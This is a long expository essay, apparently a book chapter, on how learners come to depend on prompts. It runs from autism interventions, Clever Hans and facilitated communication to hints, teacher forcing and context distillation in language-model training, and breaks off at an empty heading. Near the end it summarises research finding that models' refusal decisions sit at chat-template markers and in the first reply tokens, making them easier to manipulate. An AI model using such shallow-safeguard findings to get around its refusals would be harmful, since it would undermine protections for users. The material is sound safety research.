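Part of the reason for trying the last treatment was a study in which Walls and colleagues (1984) taught people to assemble objects. Learners who had unlimited time before a prompt made the most errors but needed the least training time. But the tasks were new to them, so the result did not show what would happen with people who were already waiting for prompts.

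Gorgan counted a skill as mastered after two sessions in a row with at least 80% unprompted correct responses. The table gives the number of sessions to mastery:

| Participant | Better rewards | Prompt fading | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph, 16 | Not mastered | 8 | 4 |
| Benny, 14 | 6 | Not mastered | Not mastered |
| Mario, 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Finn, 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

A treatment recorded as "not mastered" might still have worked with more sessions. Gorgan stopped any treatment that had not succeeded after twice as many sessions as the participant's fastest treatment took, and Benny was improving with prompt fading when it ended.

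The most convincing evidence for Ralph came after the comparison between treatments, when Gorgan also stopped prompting him on making a microwave meal, a chore he had failed to master with better rewards. He mastered it in two sessions, the fewest the rule allowed, so he could do nearly all the steps as soon as the prompts stopped. Better rewards may have failed earlier because he waited through the five seconds before the prompt too often to earn them. The comparison itself is weaker evidence because drying laundry and heating a meal differ in more than the prompts.

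Benny best illustrates why waiting and not knowing need different remedies. After the comparison, Gorgan offered better rewards for both sets Benny had not mastered. He mastered the set from prompt fading in three sessions, so he had probably learned those descriptions already and had still been waiting to hear them. The set from the no-prompt treatment took 45 sessions and also required error correction, in which Gorgan repeated each missed trial until Benny answered correctly on his own. Nobody had told him those descriptions during the treatment, and he had made many errors, which persisted.

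Mario's and Finn's results are less informative about the treatments. Finn also mastered a control set, for which he got praise for correct answers but no prompts. He may have learned the pattern of naming the animal and then the action from his other sets and applied it to the control set. The same could be true of Mario, who mastered his no-prompt set in five sessions while hearing full descriptions of other animals in the other two treatments. A separate problem is that Mario mastered his prompt-fading set before Gorgan had finished shortening the prompt.

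The version Gorgan and Kodak published in 2019 covers three participants, whose results, as reported by Weyman and colleagues, match those of Ralph, Benny and Mario. Gorgan concludes that practitioners should test the treatments on each learner instead of looking for one that works best for everyone. That is sensible, but one set per treatment is not enough to identify a learner's best treatment, because one set may be easier than another. Gorgan does report informally that Benny's best treatment later worked for washing his hands and asking for a break, and that Ralph's worked for cooking macaroni and cheese.

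### When waiting leads to self-injury

Withholding prompts can cause worse problems than a few wrong answers. Weyman and colleagues treated Scarlett, a 16-year-old with autism and an intellectual disability who hit, bit and scratched herself, partly to get toys. They taught her to press a "Toys, please" button on a tablet instead, and stopped giving her toys for self-injury. The therapist prompted her immediately at first, then after one second, then after increasingly long delays. Scarlett sometimes pressed the button unprompted, but she stopped pressing it altogether once the therapist stopped prompting her.

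Since Scarlett had pressed the button unprompted before, she was at least capable of doing so. Weyman and colleagues then alternated four treatments in sessions of five minutes. Three of them gave her 15 seconds to ask before a prompt. In one of these, a therapist also gave her attention after an unprompted request but not after a prompted one. In another, the therapist gradually shortened the spoken prompt "Press the button". In the third, the therapist took her finger and guided it to the button. The fourth treatment used no prompts. The table gives the average number of responses per minute:

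| Treatment | Unprompted requests | Prompted requests | Self-injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only after unprompted requests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Physical guidance after 15 seconds | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Shortening the spoken prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No prompts | 0.3 | None | 1.4 |

Weyman and colleagues included physical guidance because an earlier assessment had suggested that Scarlett also hurt herself to avoid social contact. They expected her to ask sooner to avoid the therapist's touch, since guidance would make waiting more unpleasant without changing the toy. Her parents agreed to it, but a treatment that works because someone dislikes being touched needs a stronger justification than one that offers a better reward. Guidance produced only slightly more unprompted requests than extra attention did. Attention was an odd reward for someone who avoided social contact, so the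 comparison may underestimate what a better reward could have achieved.

The averages also leave out how Scarlett's requests changed over time. At first, she never asked for toys in the treatment without prompts. Her unprompted requests then rose in that treatment and under physical guidance within a session of each other. She was learning to press the same button in all four treatments, so what she learned in one could easily carry over to the others, even though the therapists wore different-coloured shirts to help her tell the treatments apart. The experiment therefore cannot show which treatment got her to ask.

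When Weyman and colleagues used only the no-prompt treatment, Scarlett asked often and mostly stopped hurting herself. Self-injury returned when they made it a way to get toys again, and fell to zero when they restored the treatment. Earlier, while they were alternating the four treatments, she had hurt herself in all of them, though she had hardly done so during the original communication training. Weyman and colleagues suggest that future researchers measure how quickly a person responds instead of counting responses, which should reduce self-injury during treatment.

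## Prompts the trainer does not know they are giving

A teacher who has stopped pointing to the right card may still look at it. If the child has learned to follow her eyes, her probe contains a prompt that she does not know about, and she will conclude from a perfect score that the child can read. The best-documented case of this kind is that of the horse Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Hans seemed able to read, spell, add and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had spent years giving him lessons with wooden pins and a counting frame, with carrots for correct answers. Von Osten charged no admission and let other people question the horse. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes how he compared trials on which the questioner knew the answer with trials on which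 the questioner did not:

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the addition problems, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both. They repeated each problem once they knew the sum. Hans did badly only when they didn't know it. A tired or stubborn horse would have done badly on both kinds of trial, so Hans must have been getting the answers from the questioner.

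Von Osten thought that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind, and offered tests as proof. When he blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left the sound unblocked, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst could not reproduce this pattern, and attributed it to von Osten's own expectations.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, so that the horse could hear the questioner but not always see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 50 of 56 (89%) when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. On another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner.

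An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how easily results can mislead when the blinders don't reliably block the horse's view. Hans got 24% right on 25 trials in which he could not see the questioner, and 72% right on 39 in which it was doubtful whether he could. Counting the doubtful trials as unseen, as von Osten did, raises the first score to 53% and makes Hans seem to manage fairly well without visual cues.

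The cues were small movements of the head and body. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, which made their heads jerk up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst tried to confirm the order of events with stopwatches, but von Osten's movements were so slight that the timings were unconvincing at first.

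Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but straightened up at 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped only to write a note. The signals worked reliably up to three and a half metres away and not at all beyond four and a half.

Pfungst later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was watching for. In related tests, where people thought of a direction or of "yes" or "no", even those who knew the secret found it hard to keep their heads and eyes still. A trainer's sincere assurance that she gave no cue is therefore very weak evidence that she gave none.

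Pfungst could only reconstruct how Hans had learned. In the early lessons the pins, balls and spoken words kept changing, but von Osten always straightened up at the right tap, and Hans got a carrot if he happened to stop then. As the horse improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movement became smaller. If this is right, he was fading a prompt he had never meant to give. Even the faintest jerk still marked the right tap, just as a finger pointing from a distance can still identify a card, so control did not pass to the numbers.

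### Typing with a supported hand

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a disabled person who is typing or pointing at letters. Rosemary Crossley first used the method in Australia with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, it seemed to reveal abilities that nobody had suspected. It also played a part in several prosecutions, and some of the typed messages were allegations of sexual abuse, so it mattered a great deal who had composed them.

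*Perspective*, a 2022 defence of the method, compares the original plan to prompt fading. The facilitator would steady the hand and withdraw the support as the typist became more skilled. On this view, the touch is a prompt for the movement, and the typist chooses the letters.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz (1993) tested whether that was so at a centre for people with developmental disabilities in New York State. Facilitated Communication's *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website run by critics of the method, describes the experiment in detail. The nine facilitators firmly believed in the method. All 12 autistic typists had reliably typed at least single words with them, and nine reportedly typed full sentences. A screen hid the typist's picture from the facilitator, and the pair had to name it under these conditions:

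- only the typist saw a picture, and the facilitator supported the typing;
- only the typist saw a picture, and the facilitator could encourage but not touch;
- both saw the same picture, with support;
- each saw a different picture, with support.

Judges who did not know the method scored the answers. According to the post, none of the 180 trials produced a clear correct answer for the typist's picture. When the typist and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture. Wheeler and colleagues had expected to find at least some evidence that the typists were writing the answers themselves, but concluded that the facilitators were controlling the typing without knowing it.

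Other researchers have kept information from facilitators with barriers, earphones or blindfolds, or by telling the typist something while the facilitator was away. Behaviorist Book Club lists a negative result from an experiment with ten autistic adults that varied both what the facilitator knew and how much help the facilitator gave. Schlosser and colleagues (2014) systematically reviewed the controlled studies and concluded that the facilitators were composing the messages. Hemsley and colleagues (2018) looked for newer studies and found no new evidence that the disabled typists were composing them.

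Proponents reply that many autistic people struggle to find words, especially under pressure. This could explain some failures, but it would have to apply on nearly every trial. Suppose that in only 60 of the 180 trials the typist had support from a facilitator who did not know the answer, and that typists found the right word one time in ten. The chance of no correct answers would still be about 1 in 560. Word-finding trouble also cannot explain why a typist looking at one picture would name another that only the facilitator could see.

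A different defence is that the text shows signs of the typist's own style. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text written with physical facilitation* (2023) is one example. But a facilitator who thinks of one typist as blunt and another as poetic may well produce different styles for them, as a novelist does for different characters. The typist might also affect the rhythm or spelling without choosing what to say. Style is therefore much weaker evidence of authorship than a correct answer that the facilitator could not have known.

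The 2021 accelerometry report linked the question of authorship to measurements of movement. Such measurements can help show whether a facilitator is pushing the typist's hand, but not who chose the letter. A typist could start every movement in response to a slight change of pressure, just as Hans moved his own foot in response to his questioners' cues.

For the same reason, removing the helper's hand does not rule out cueing. *Perspective* lists a facilitator's presence, even without touch, as a possible form of support. In some kinds of assisted spelling, a helper holds up a letterboard while the person points, and could cue the person by moving the board or looking at a letter. Allen (2026), in *MAHA's treatments for autism*, reports on a campaign for US government agencies to pay for training in assisted spelling, although leading professional organisations do not believe it works. The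 Star's *The assisted spelling technique* (2026) also describes scientists as unconvinced.

A failed test does not show that the typist understands nothing. He may recognise a picture of a key but have no way to say so, while his facilitator's answer appears on the screen. The horse Hans had learned to read his questioner, but a typist whose hand the facilitator steers may not have learned any cue. Such steering is closer to full physical guidance than to pointing.

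### Glances, card positions and the order of trials

Teachers have many chances to make smaller versions of the same mistake in lessons with cards. LeBlanc and Grow (2015), in *Maximizing Stimulus Control*, a workshop for people who teach autistic children, warn against looking at the correct item, laying it down first, resting a hand near the wrong ones, or changing tone on the right word. A teacher who leans forward as she says "stand up" may also be giving the answer with her posture.

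Children can use such cues. In an experiment by Hempkin and colleagues (2025), summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Three contextual cues and their influence on naming in children*, an adult named toys for six autistic and six typically developing preschoolers. The children named more toys correctly when the adult also looked, pointed and spoke in an excited voice. The adult gave these cues deliberately, and they may have helped the children learn by showing which toy a new word referred to. They do harm when the adult keeps giving them in a test. The evidence conflicts, though, on whether children with autism and intellectual disabilities use a speaker's gaze or pointing to work out what a new word refers to, according to an abstract on Behaviorist Book Club.

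The layout of the cards can give away the answer even if the teacher keeps still. If she puts the right card in the middle on half the trials, a child who always touches the middle one scores 50% instead of 33%. The order of trials can be worse. If she asks for "cup" ten times in a row, then "cap" ten times, then "hat", a child can try the cards until one earns a toy and then keep choosing it. The child will get at least eight out of ten right in every block without listening to what she says. LeBlanc and Grow therefore advise teaching at least three items together, changing the requested item from trial to trial, and rotating the positions.

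Rotating card positions in one's head is difficult, so a written plan helps. Behaviorist Book Club describes a randomised trial with 40 participants in which LeBlanc and colleagues (2020) tested data sheets that set out what to present on each teaching trial. Staff who used them rotated the cards more accurately than staff with standard sheets. This result measures the teaching and doesn't show whether the children learn more.

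Errors can reveal which cue a learner is following. LeBlanc and Grow suggest calculating how often the child chooses each position and each card. Pfungst analysed errors in a similar way when Hans had to fetch coloured cloths from a row. In 73% of the 63 errors Hans made with von Osten, he chose the cloth next to the right one. With five cloths, random errors would land on a neighbour only 40% of the time. Hans was evidently going in the direction von Osten faced and making little use of the colours.

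LeBlanc and Grow tell teachers to practise keeping the face, hands and voice neutral, to study videos, and to check now and then for lapses. This should remove the obvious cues, but Pfungst's laboratory results suggest that some will remain. A teacher who needs to be sure should therefore arrange the test so that she does not know the correct answer.

### Testing without the trainer's knowledge

The tests of Hans and of facilitated communication share a design. The experimenter controls separately what the trainer knows and what the learner perceives, and then sees which of the two the answers follow. For a child who has to find the word "cup", the possibilities are:

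| What the teacher believes | What a correct choice would mean | What a wrong choice would mean |
|---|---|---|
| She knows where "cup" is | The child may be reading or following her | The child is not reliably doing either |
| She does not know where it is | The child is reading or guessing | The child may have needed her cues |
| She thinks it is where "hat" is | The child is reading or guessing | If the child picks "hat", she may be the cue |

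To set up this test, a second adult can arrange the cards behind a folder so that the child can see them but the teacher cannot, then move out of the child's sight. The teacher says "cup" and notes which position the child touches, and the adults score the answers afterwards. Pfungst's placards worked similarly, since the questioner knew the word but not where its placard hung. The teacher cannot reward only correct choices during the test, but she can give a toy now and then for taking part.

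Some trials should use the same folder and the same second adult while the teacher does know the answer. If the child does well on these trials and badly on those where the teacher does not know the answer, the unfamiliar arrangement is not the cause. Pfungst took this precaution when he alternated his two kinds of trial.

It is also safest if nobody the child can see knows the answer, because a learner who ignores a crowd may still watch the person who feeds them. Hans got only 2 of 21 problems right when some twenty spectators knew the solutions but Pfungst, the questioner, did not. But on a test of calendar dates, he gave four correct answers while his keeper, who had worked out the dates, stood nearby.

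A recorded voice and a tablet remove the teacher's glances and tone, but a program can have patterns of its own. On Niland's tablet, the pictures stayed in the same positions, which helped Miles.

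## Hints and partial answers in AI training

During training, a language model usually sees the correct beginning of each answer it has to continue. In use, it continues from its own words instead. The correct beginning is therefore a training cue, and engineers deliberately add others, such as hints, partial solutions and detailed instructions.

### Following a supplied path

Teacher forcing is the standard way to train a model on complete answers. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, a model that makes a mistake has to continue from it. If it picks a wrong token 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%.

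*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a failure that starts earlier, in which the correct beginning of the answer keeps the model from learning the task at all. The task is to find a path through a network of numbered points, where several paths leave a starting point and never meet again. The input lists all the links in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Suppose five paths leave point 7, and the one ending at the goal, point 31, runs 7, 12, 45, 3, 31.

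Teacher forcing gives the model the 12 before it has to predict the next point, so it can ignore the goal and just find the link from 12 to 45 in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this trick after Clever Hans. It works for every step except the first, because five links leave point 7. The model could find the first step by working backwards from the goal, since only one link leads to 31, only one leads to 3, and so on back to 12.

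Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 such networks. GPT-2 Large had already learned from ordinary text, while GPT-Mini and Mamba started from scratch. The table shows their accuracy on new networks with five paths:

| Training and test | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, whole path unaided | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Teacher forcing, rest of the path after a supplied first step | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
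| Teacher forcing, path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Training without the correct preceding points | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

Unaided, the models chose the right path about one time in five, or about half the time when there were two paths, as they would have by guessing. For the second row, the experimenters supplied a random first step. This step was usually wrong, the equivalent of pointing at the wrong card, and the models followed that path to its end.

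In this failure, unlike in blocking, no cue gives away the first step, so the model's error there stays large and could in principle drive learning. But finding the first step requires working back through the whole path, and the model could have learned to do that from the later points if the trick had not made them easy to predict. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict the first step alone, it scored 18.9%.

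In the last row of the table, a meaningless symbol replaced the correct preceding points during training, but the models still had to produce the whole path. GPT-2 Large learned the points nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backwards. The other two models learned nothing, so removing the help from the start of training can leave a weaker model unable to learn the task. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) solved the same task with a training objective that does not always make the model predict the next token from the ones before it.

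It is uncertain how far the result extends. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the task is designed so that following links is enough for every point after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has the same problem. A model that writes out its working could also list the path backwards before answering, which all three models did easily. The experiment is good evidence that a training cue can prevent learning, but it does not show that current models cannot plan.

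### Fading out the correct words

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried a method similar to a teacher's fading of prompts. They began training by giving the model the correct previous token, then replaced it more and more often with the model's own prediction. They reported better results on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition. *Chained Predictions Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the help has to come first because a new model's guesses are so inaccurate that feeding them back is counterproductive.

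The method changes the words the model sees but not the words it has to produce, which can train it to make mistakes. Suppose the correct caption is "two dogs run on grass" and the model's own first word is "dogs". The target for the second word is still "dogs", so training makes "dogs dogs" more probable. If this happens often, the model may do best by predicting each word from the picture and the word's position in the sentence, largely ignoring what it has just written. Fading with children does not have this problem, because a child's mistake on one trial does not change which card is right on the next.

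Reinforcement learning avoids this fault because the grader scores the answer that the model actually wrote.

### When every attempt fails

A different weakness of reinforcement learning is that a model learns little from problems it never solves. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at each problem. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and nothing changes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

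A hint can give a model some successes to learn from. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of adding up all number bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b* the two numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. A useful hint would be that 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56. The model still has to see that *b* + 7 must divide 56, find the bases 21 and 49, and add them to get 70. If the hint is the full solution, the model can copy the answer.

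Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, show with a small calculation why copying can win. Imagine that a model has two habits. Copying always works with the hint and never without it, while reasoning works 40% of the time either way. If the model copies on a share *θ* of problems, its accuracy is

- with the hint: *θ* + 0.4(1 − *θ*)
- without the hint: 0.4(1 − *θ*)

Training with the hint rewards the model for copying it more often (a higher *θ*), until the model copies it every time. The model then scores 100% with the hint and 0% without it. A child who waits for the teacher to point to the answer also does well by following a cue.

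### Hints that depend on failure

Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, tested this in a simulation. Each artificial problem required a series of choices among 16 options. Hard problems included four choices on which the learner began with no preference, so it had a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all four right. It could also skip the reasoning and name one of 100 possible answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems without hints:

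| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 99.1% | 0% |
| Full solution always shown | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| No hints, plus imitation of the solutions | 99.7% | 12.8% |
| Hints only after failure | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The learner that always saw the solution could score perfectly by reading out the answer, but without the solution it guessed. It failed even the easy problems, although from the starting probabilities it should have solved between 23% and 63% of them before training, depending on their length. Its partial ability did not stop the hint from taking control, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule suggested existing ability might, because reading out the answer earned more reward than reasoning. The simulation did not test a learner that had already mastered the task.

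In the successful method, the model first tries every problem unaided. If all its attempts at a problem fail, it sees one more piece of the solution on the next pass through the data. If at least one succeeds, it sees one piece fewer. Phan and colleagues keep an answer written with a hint only if it is correct and all the unaided attempts were wrong. They then train the model to give that answer to the original problem without the hint.

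The supplied solutions were wrong on three of the eight kinds of hard choice, and imitating them reproduced the errors. Deleting the hint was not enough either, because when the method always showed the full solution, the model memorised answers to 71% of the hard training problems but scored 1% on new ones.

Phan and colleagues built this shortcut into the simulation, so real models might have behaved differently. But a model that handles images and text behaved much the same way when they always gave it the full hint. It quickly earned high training rewards with answers of only a few tokens and did poorly without the hint.

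When answering without hints, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (an open model from Alibaba) averaged 16.1% on four sets of mathematics problems before training, 19.7% after training without hints and 26.8% after training with hints that depended on whether it failed. The method of *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), which supplies the key insight instead of the solution, averaged 21.8%. The method of *QuestA* (2025), which adds part of a solution to the question, averaged 19.5%, so its hints gave no lasting benefit in this comparison.

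### Withdrawing written advice

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison of faded and permanent help. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in a text-based game, such as heating an object and putting it away. The help was a set of files containing written advice, such as to take an object that needs cleaning straight to the nearest sink.

In the main version, the model could use up to six files in the first third of training, three in the second and none in the last. Lu and colleagues regularly compared the model's success with and without each file and kept only those that still helped. Here is the percentage of tasks the trained models completed:

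| Files allowed during training | With the files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 6, then 3, then none | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| 6 throughout | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| None | Not reported | 78.9 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, then none | 70.3 | 71.1 |

With the advice files available, the faded and permanent versions looked equally good. Without them, the faded version, which had the files withdrawn during training, did 9 points better than a model trained without the files. The permanent version, which kept them throughout training, did 6 points worse than that model.

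The damage varied by task. After training with all six files throughout, the model completed 95% of heating tasks with the files and 26% without them, but it did slightly better without them on tasks involving two objects. An overall score would hide this variation, just as a child's total score hides confusion between two particular words.

Gradual withdrawal alone is not enough to rely on, since the model in the last row, which had its advice withdrawn more slowly, did worse than one that never had advice. In another version, Lu and colleagues removed files on the usual schedule but chose which ones to keep at random. That model completed 76.6% of tasks with the files and 62.9% without them, even though it had spent the last third of training without any. Either the choice of files matters a great deal or the results vary widely from run to run, and Lu and colleagues would need to repeat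 each version several times to tell which.

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) found a smaller difference on mathematics problems. When tested without hints, models averaged 62.6% after training that withdrew the hints and 60.8% after training that kept them fixed. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence on hints. That seems backwards, because dependence would make models trained with fixed hints do worse when the hints disappear. Still, the gap of 1.8 points suggests that any dependence was mild. A more direct test would compare each model's scores with and without hints.

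### Correcting for help that stays

Withdrawal is not the only way to prevent dependence. Agrawal and colleagues keep the hints but change how much each attempt counts. They multiply its influence by the ratio

probability of the attempt without the hint ÷ probability of the attempt with the hint

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. A correct hinted attempt counts, on average, for one fiftieth of its usual weight, and a wrong one for about twice its usual weight. A solution copied from the hint gets almost no credit because the model would hardly ever have written it without the hint.

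If the correction were exact, training with hints would have the same average effect as training without them. But the model would get frequent small pushes towards a correct answer, instead of a large push on the rare occasions when it finds one unaided. Agrawal and colleagues apply the correction token by token and limit its size, so the match is only approximate.

They trained on mathematics problems that the model had failed 64 times out of 64. Before training, showing more of the solution raised success on a set of hard problems from 9% to 79%. They then compared their method with three others that use partial solutions without the correction. The table gives average unaided accuracy on three other collections of problems:

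| Size of model (parameters) | No hints | Hints without correction | Hints with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% | 28.4–30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion | 23.5% | 22.7–24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% | 16.4–17.9% | 19.4% |

In the largest model, even uncorrected hints improved unaided performance. One reason may be that the fixed training set contained every problem both with and without its hint, so the model could practise without hints what it had learned with them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models are less able to transfer what they learn. The results give this some support, but each figure for the two smaller models comes from a single training run, and one of the uncorrected methods beat training without hints at every model size.

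The same ratio can also help to choose a hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures reliance as the average of log(probability with the hint ÷ probability without it) over correct attempts. If *ρ* is this average, then

unaided accuracy ≥ hinted accuracy × *e*^(−*ρ*)

If a hint gives 50% accuracy, a reliance of 0.69 guarantees at least 25% accuracy without the hint, because *e*^(−0.69) is about one half. A reliance of 3.9 guarantees only 1%. Two hints can therefore produce the same number of correct answers but differ greatly in how much of that success would remain without them.

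### Training a model to do without its instructions

Developers often put long instructions before every request, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the instructions were there. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a teacher copy of the model receives the instructions and a student copy does not. It names safety instructions as prime candidates for distillation. *SkillCore* (2026) traces such work back to 2021.

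In the version described by *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes an answer without the instructions. At each token, the training procedure compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's, then moves the student's towards them. The quantity to reduce is

Σ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Because the teacher continues from whatever the student has written, its probabilities can take a mistake into account. This avoids the "dogs dogs" problem of scheduled sampling.

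The student model never sees the instructions in training, so it cannot come to depend on them as a child can come to depend on a pointing finger. But it may learn them only partly. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks with and without the original text, which ranged from instructions for classifying hateful messages to advice on simple games. The text still helped in some combinations, which suggests that the student had not fully learned it.

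In eight of the 14 combinations, the text made the student worse, even overturning answers that the student had got right without it. Training had adjusted only what the student did without the text, and nothing had kept its behaviour stable when the text came back. This is almost the opposite of prompt dependence, and a probe without the text would not detect it. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answering differently when the text returned, which reduced the share of correct answers overturned in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average.

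A simpler kind of distillation leaves more obvious traces of the advice used in training. Developers record a model working with written advice, delete the advice from the records and fine-tune the model on what remains. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way referred to the missing advice in 12% to 46% of test runs. Their own method cut such references by 72.5% to 94.6% without lowering task success. A model can therefore work well without its advice and still write as though it were following it, which would mislead anyone reading its reasoning to learn how it reached a decision.

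### Learning from a teacher that has the answer

Developers can also give the teacher privileged information, which is information about a particular problem that won't be available when the model is in use, such as a correct solution or the error messages from a failed program. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined one such method, which had reportedly beaten reinforcement learning on programming problems. The original study had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of the checks that each program had to pass.

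Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems themselves into two sets. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 steps of training:

| Model | Distillation, familiar problems with new checks | Distillation, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

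All of these scores are for unaided answers, so the students did not depend on hints. They had learned solutions to particular problems, like the learner in Phan and colleagues' simulation that memorised its training answers.

Qwen3-8B scored 77.7% in chemistry after distillation on that subject, compared with 68.9% after reinforcement learning. But distillation lowered its average accuracy on biology, materials, physics and software tool use by 16.6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 1.6 points.

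Instructions may be easier to distil than solutions because the same instruction can apply to many questions, while a solution applies to only one. A teacher that has already seen the solution also has little need to hesitate or check its work, and Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students trained on such teachers became worse at correcting their own mistakes. Hints in reinforcement learning carry less of this risk when the model has to write its own solution and the grader checks it, but developers still need to test the model on problems for which it never had a hint.

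## Formats, instructions and software that come to control a model

Developers know when they have added a hint to a model's training, but they can more easily overlook features that stay the same in every example, such as an opening instruction, the markers around each message, the layout of the answers, or the software harness. Training never requires the model to do the task without these features, so what it learns may depend on them, even though they don't give away the answer.

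### Four cells

To find out whether a feature has gained control, developers can train one copy of a model with it and another without it, then test both copies both ways. Suppose the feature is the opening line "You are a careful maths tutor", and the two copies solve these shares of a set of problems:

| | Tested with the line | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the line | 80% | 55% |
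| Trained without the line | 62% | 60% |

The first copy loses 25 points when the line disappears. Some of that loss might occur in any model, because the line could be useful advice. The copy that never saw the line in training gains only 2 points from it, so dependence accounts for about

(80 − 55) − (62 − 60) = 23 points.

The right-hand column shows whether training with the line also did lasting harm. It did here, since the first copy scores 5 points lower without the line than a copy that never had it. A developer who compared only 80% with 60% would see a 20-point improvement and miss both problems. The advice files that Lu and colleagues kept in place throughout training had much the same effect.

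Small differences may be noise. With 1,000 independent answers per cell and accuracies around 60%, sampling error alone gives the estimate of dependence a margin of about six percentage points either way. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty.

Some features cannot be removed entirely, because an agent always needs a harness and a chat model always needs a way to mark who is speaking. In these cases, developers can train and test with two different versions of the feature.

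### Chat templates and refusals

Before a chat model receives a conversation, software wraps it in a template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that safety-trained models, when deciding whether to refuse a harmful request, relied too heavily on information gathered at the markers between the request and the reply, and that this made them easier to manipulate. Reducing this reliance looked promising as a defence.

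Other research suggests that the first words of a reply can affect whether a model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of replies, and that even a model without such training can appear safe if its reply begins with a phrase such as "I cannot". *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that mixes a safety-trained model's next-token probabilities into those of another model. A search over possible openings raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 17.5% to 30.4%. Mixing the probabilities for the first three tokens raised refusals to 92.7%, and continuing beyond six tokens added little.

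These findings are compatible because the model computes the first token of its reply at the last marker of the template, so any decision to refuse from the outset has to be available there. Finding the decision at the markers therefore does not prove that the model depends on those particular markers. A better test would give one copy of a model safety training with the usual template and another copy the same training with many different templates. If only the first copy refused less often under an unfamiliar template, the familiar markers would have gained control over its refusals.

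### Answers in the form of code

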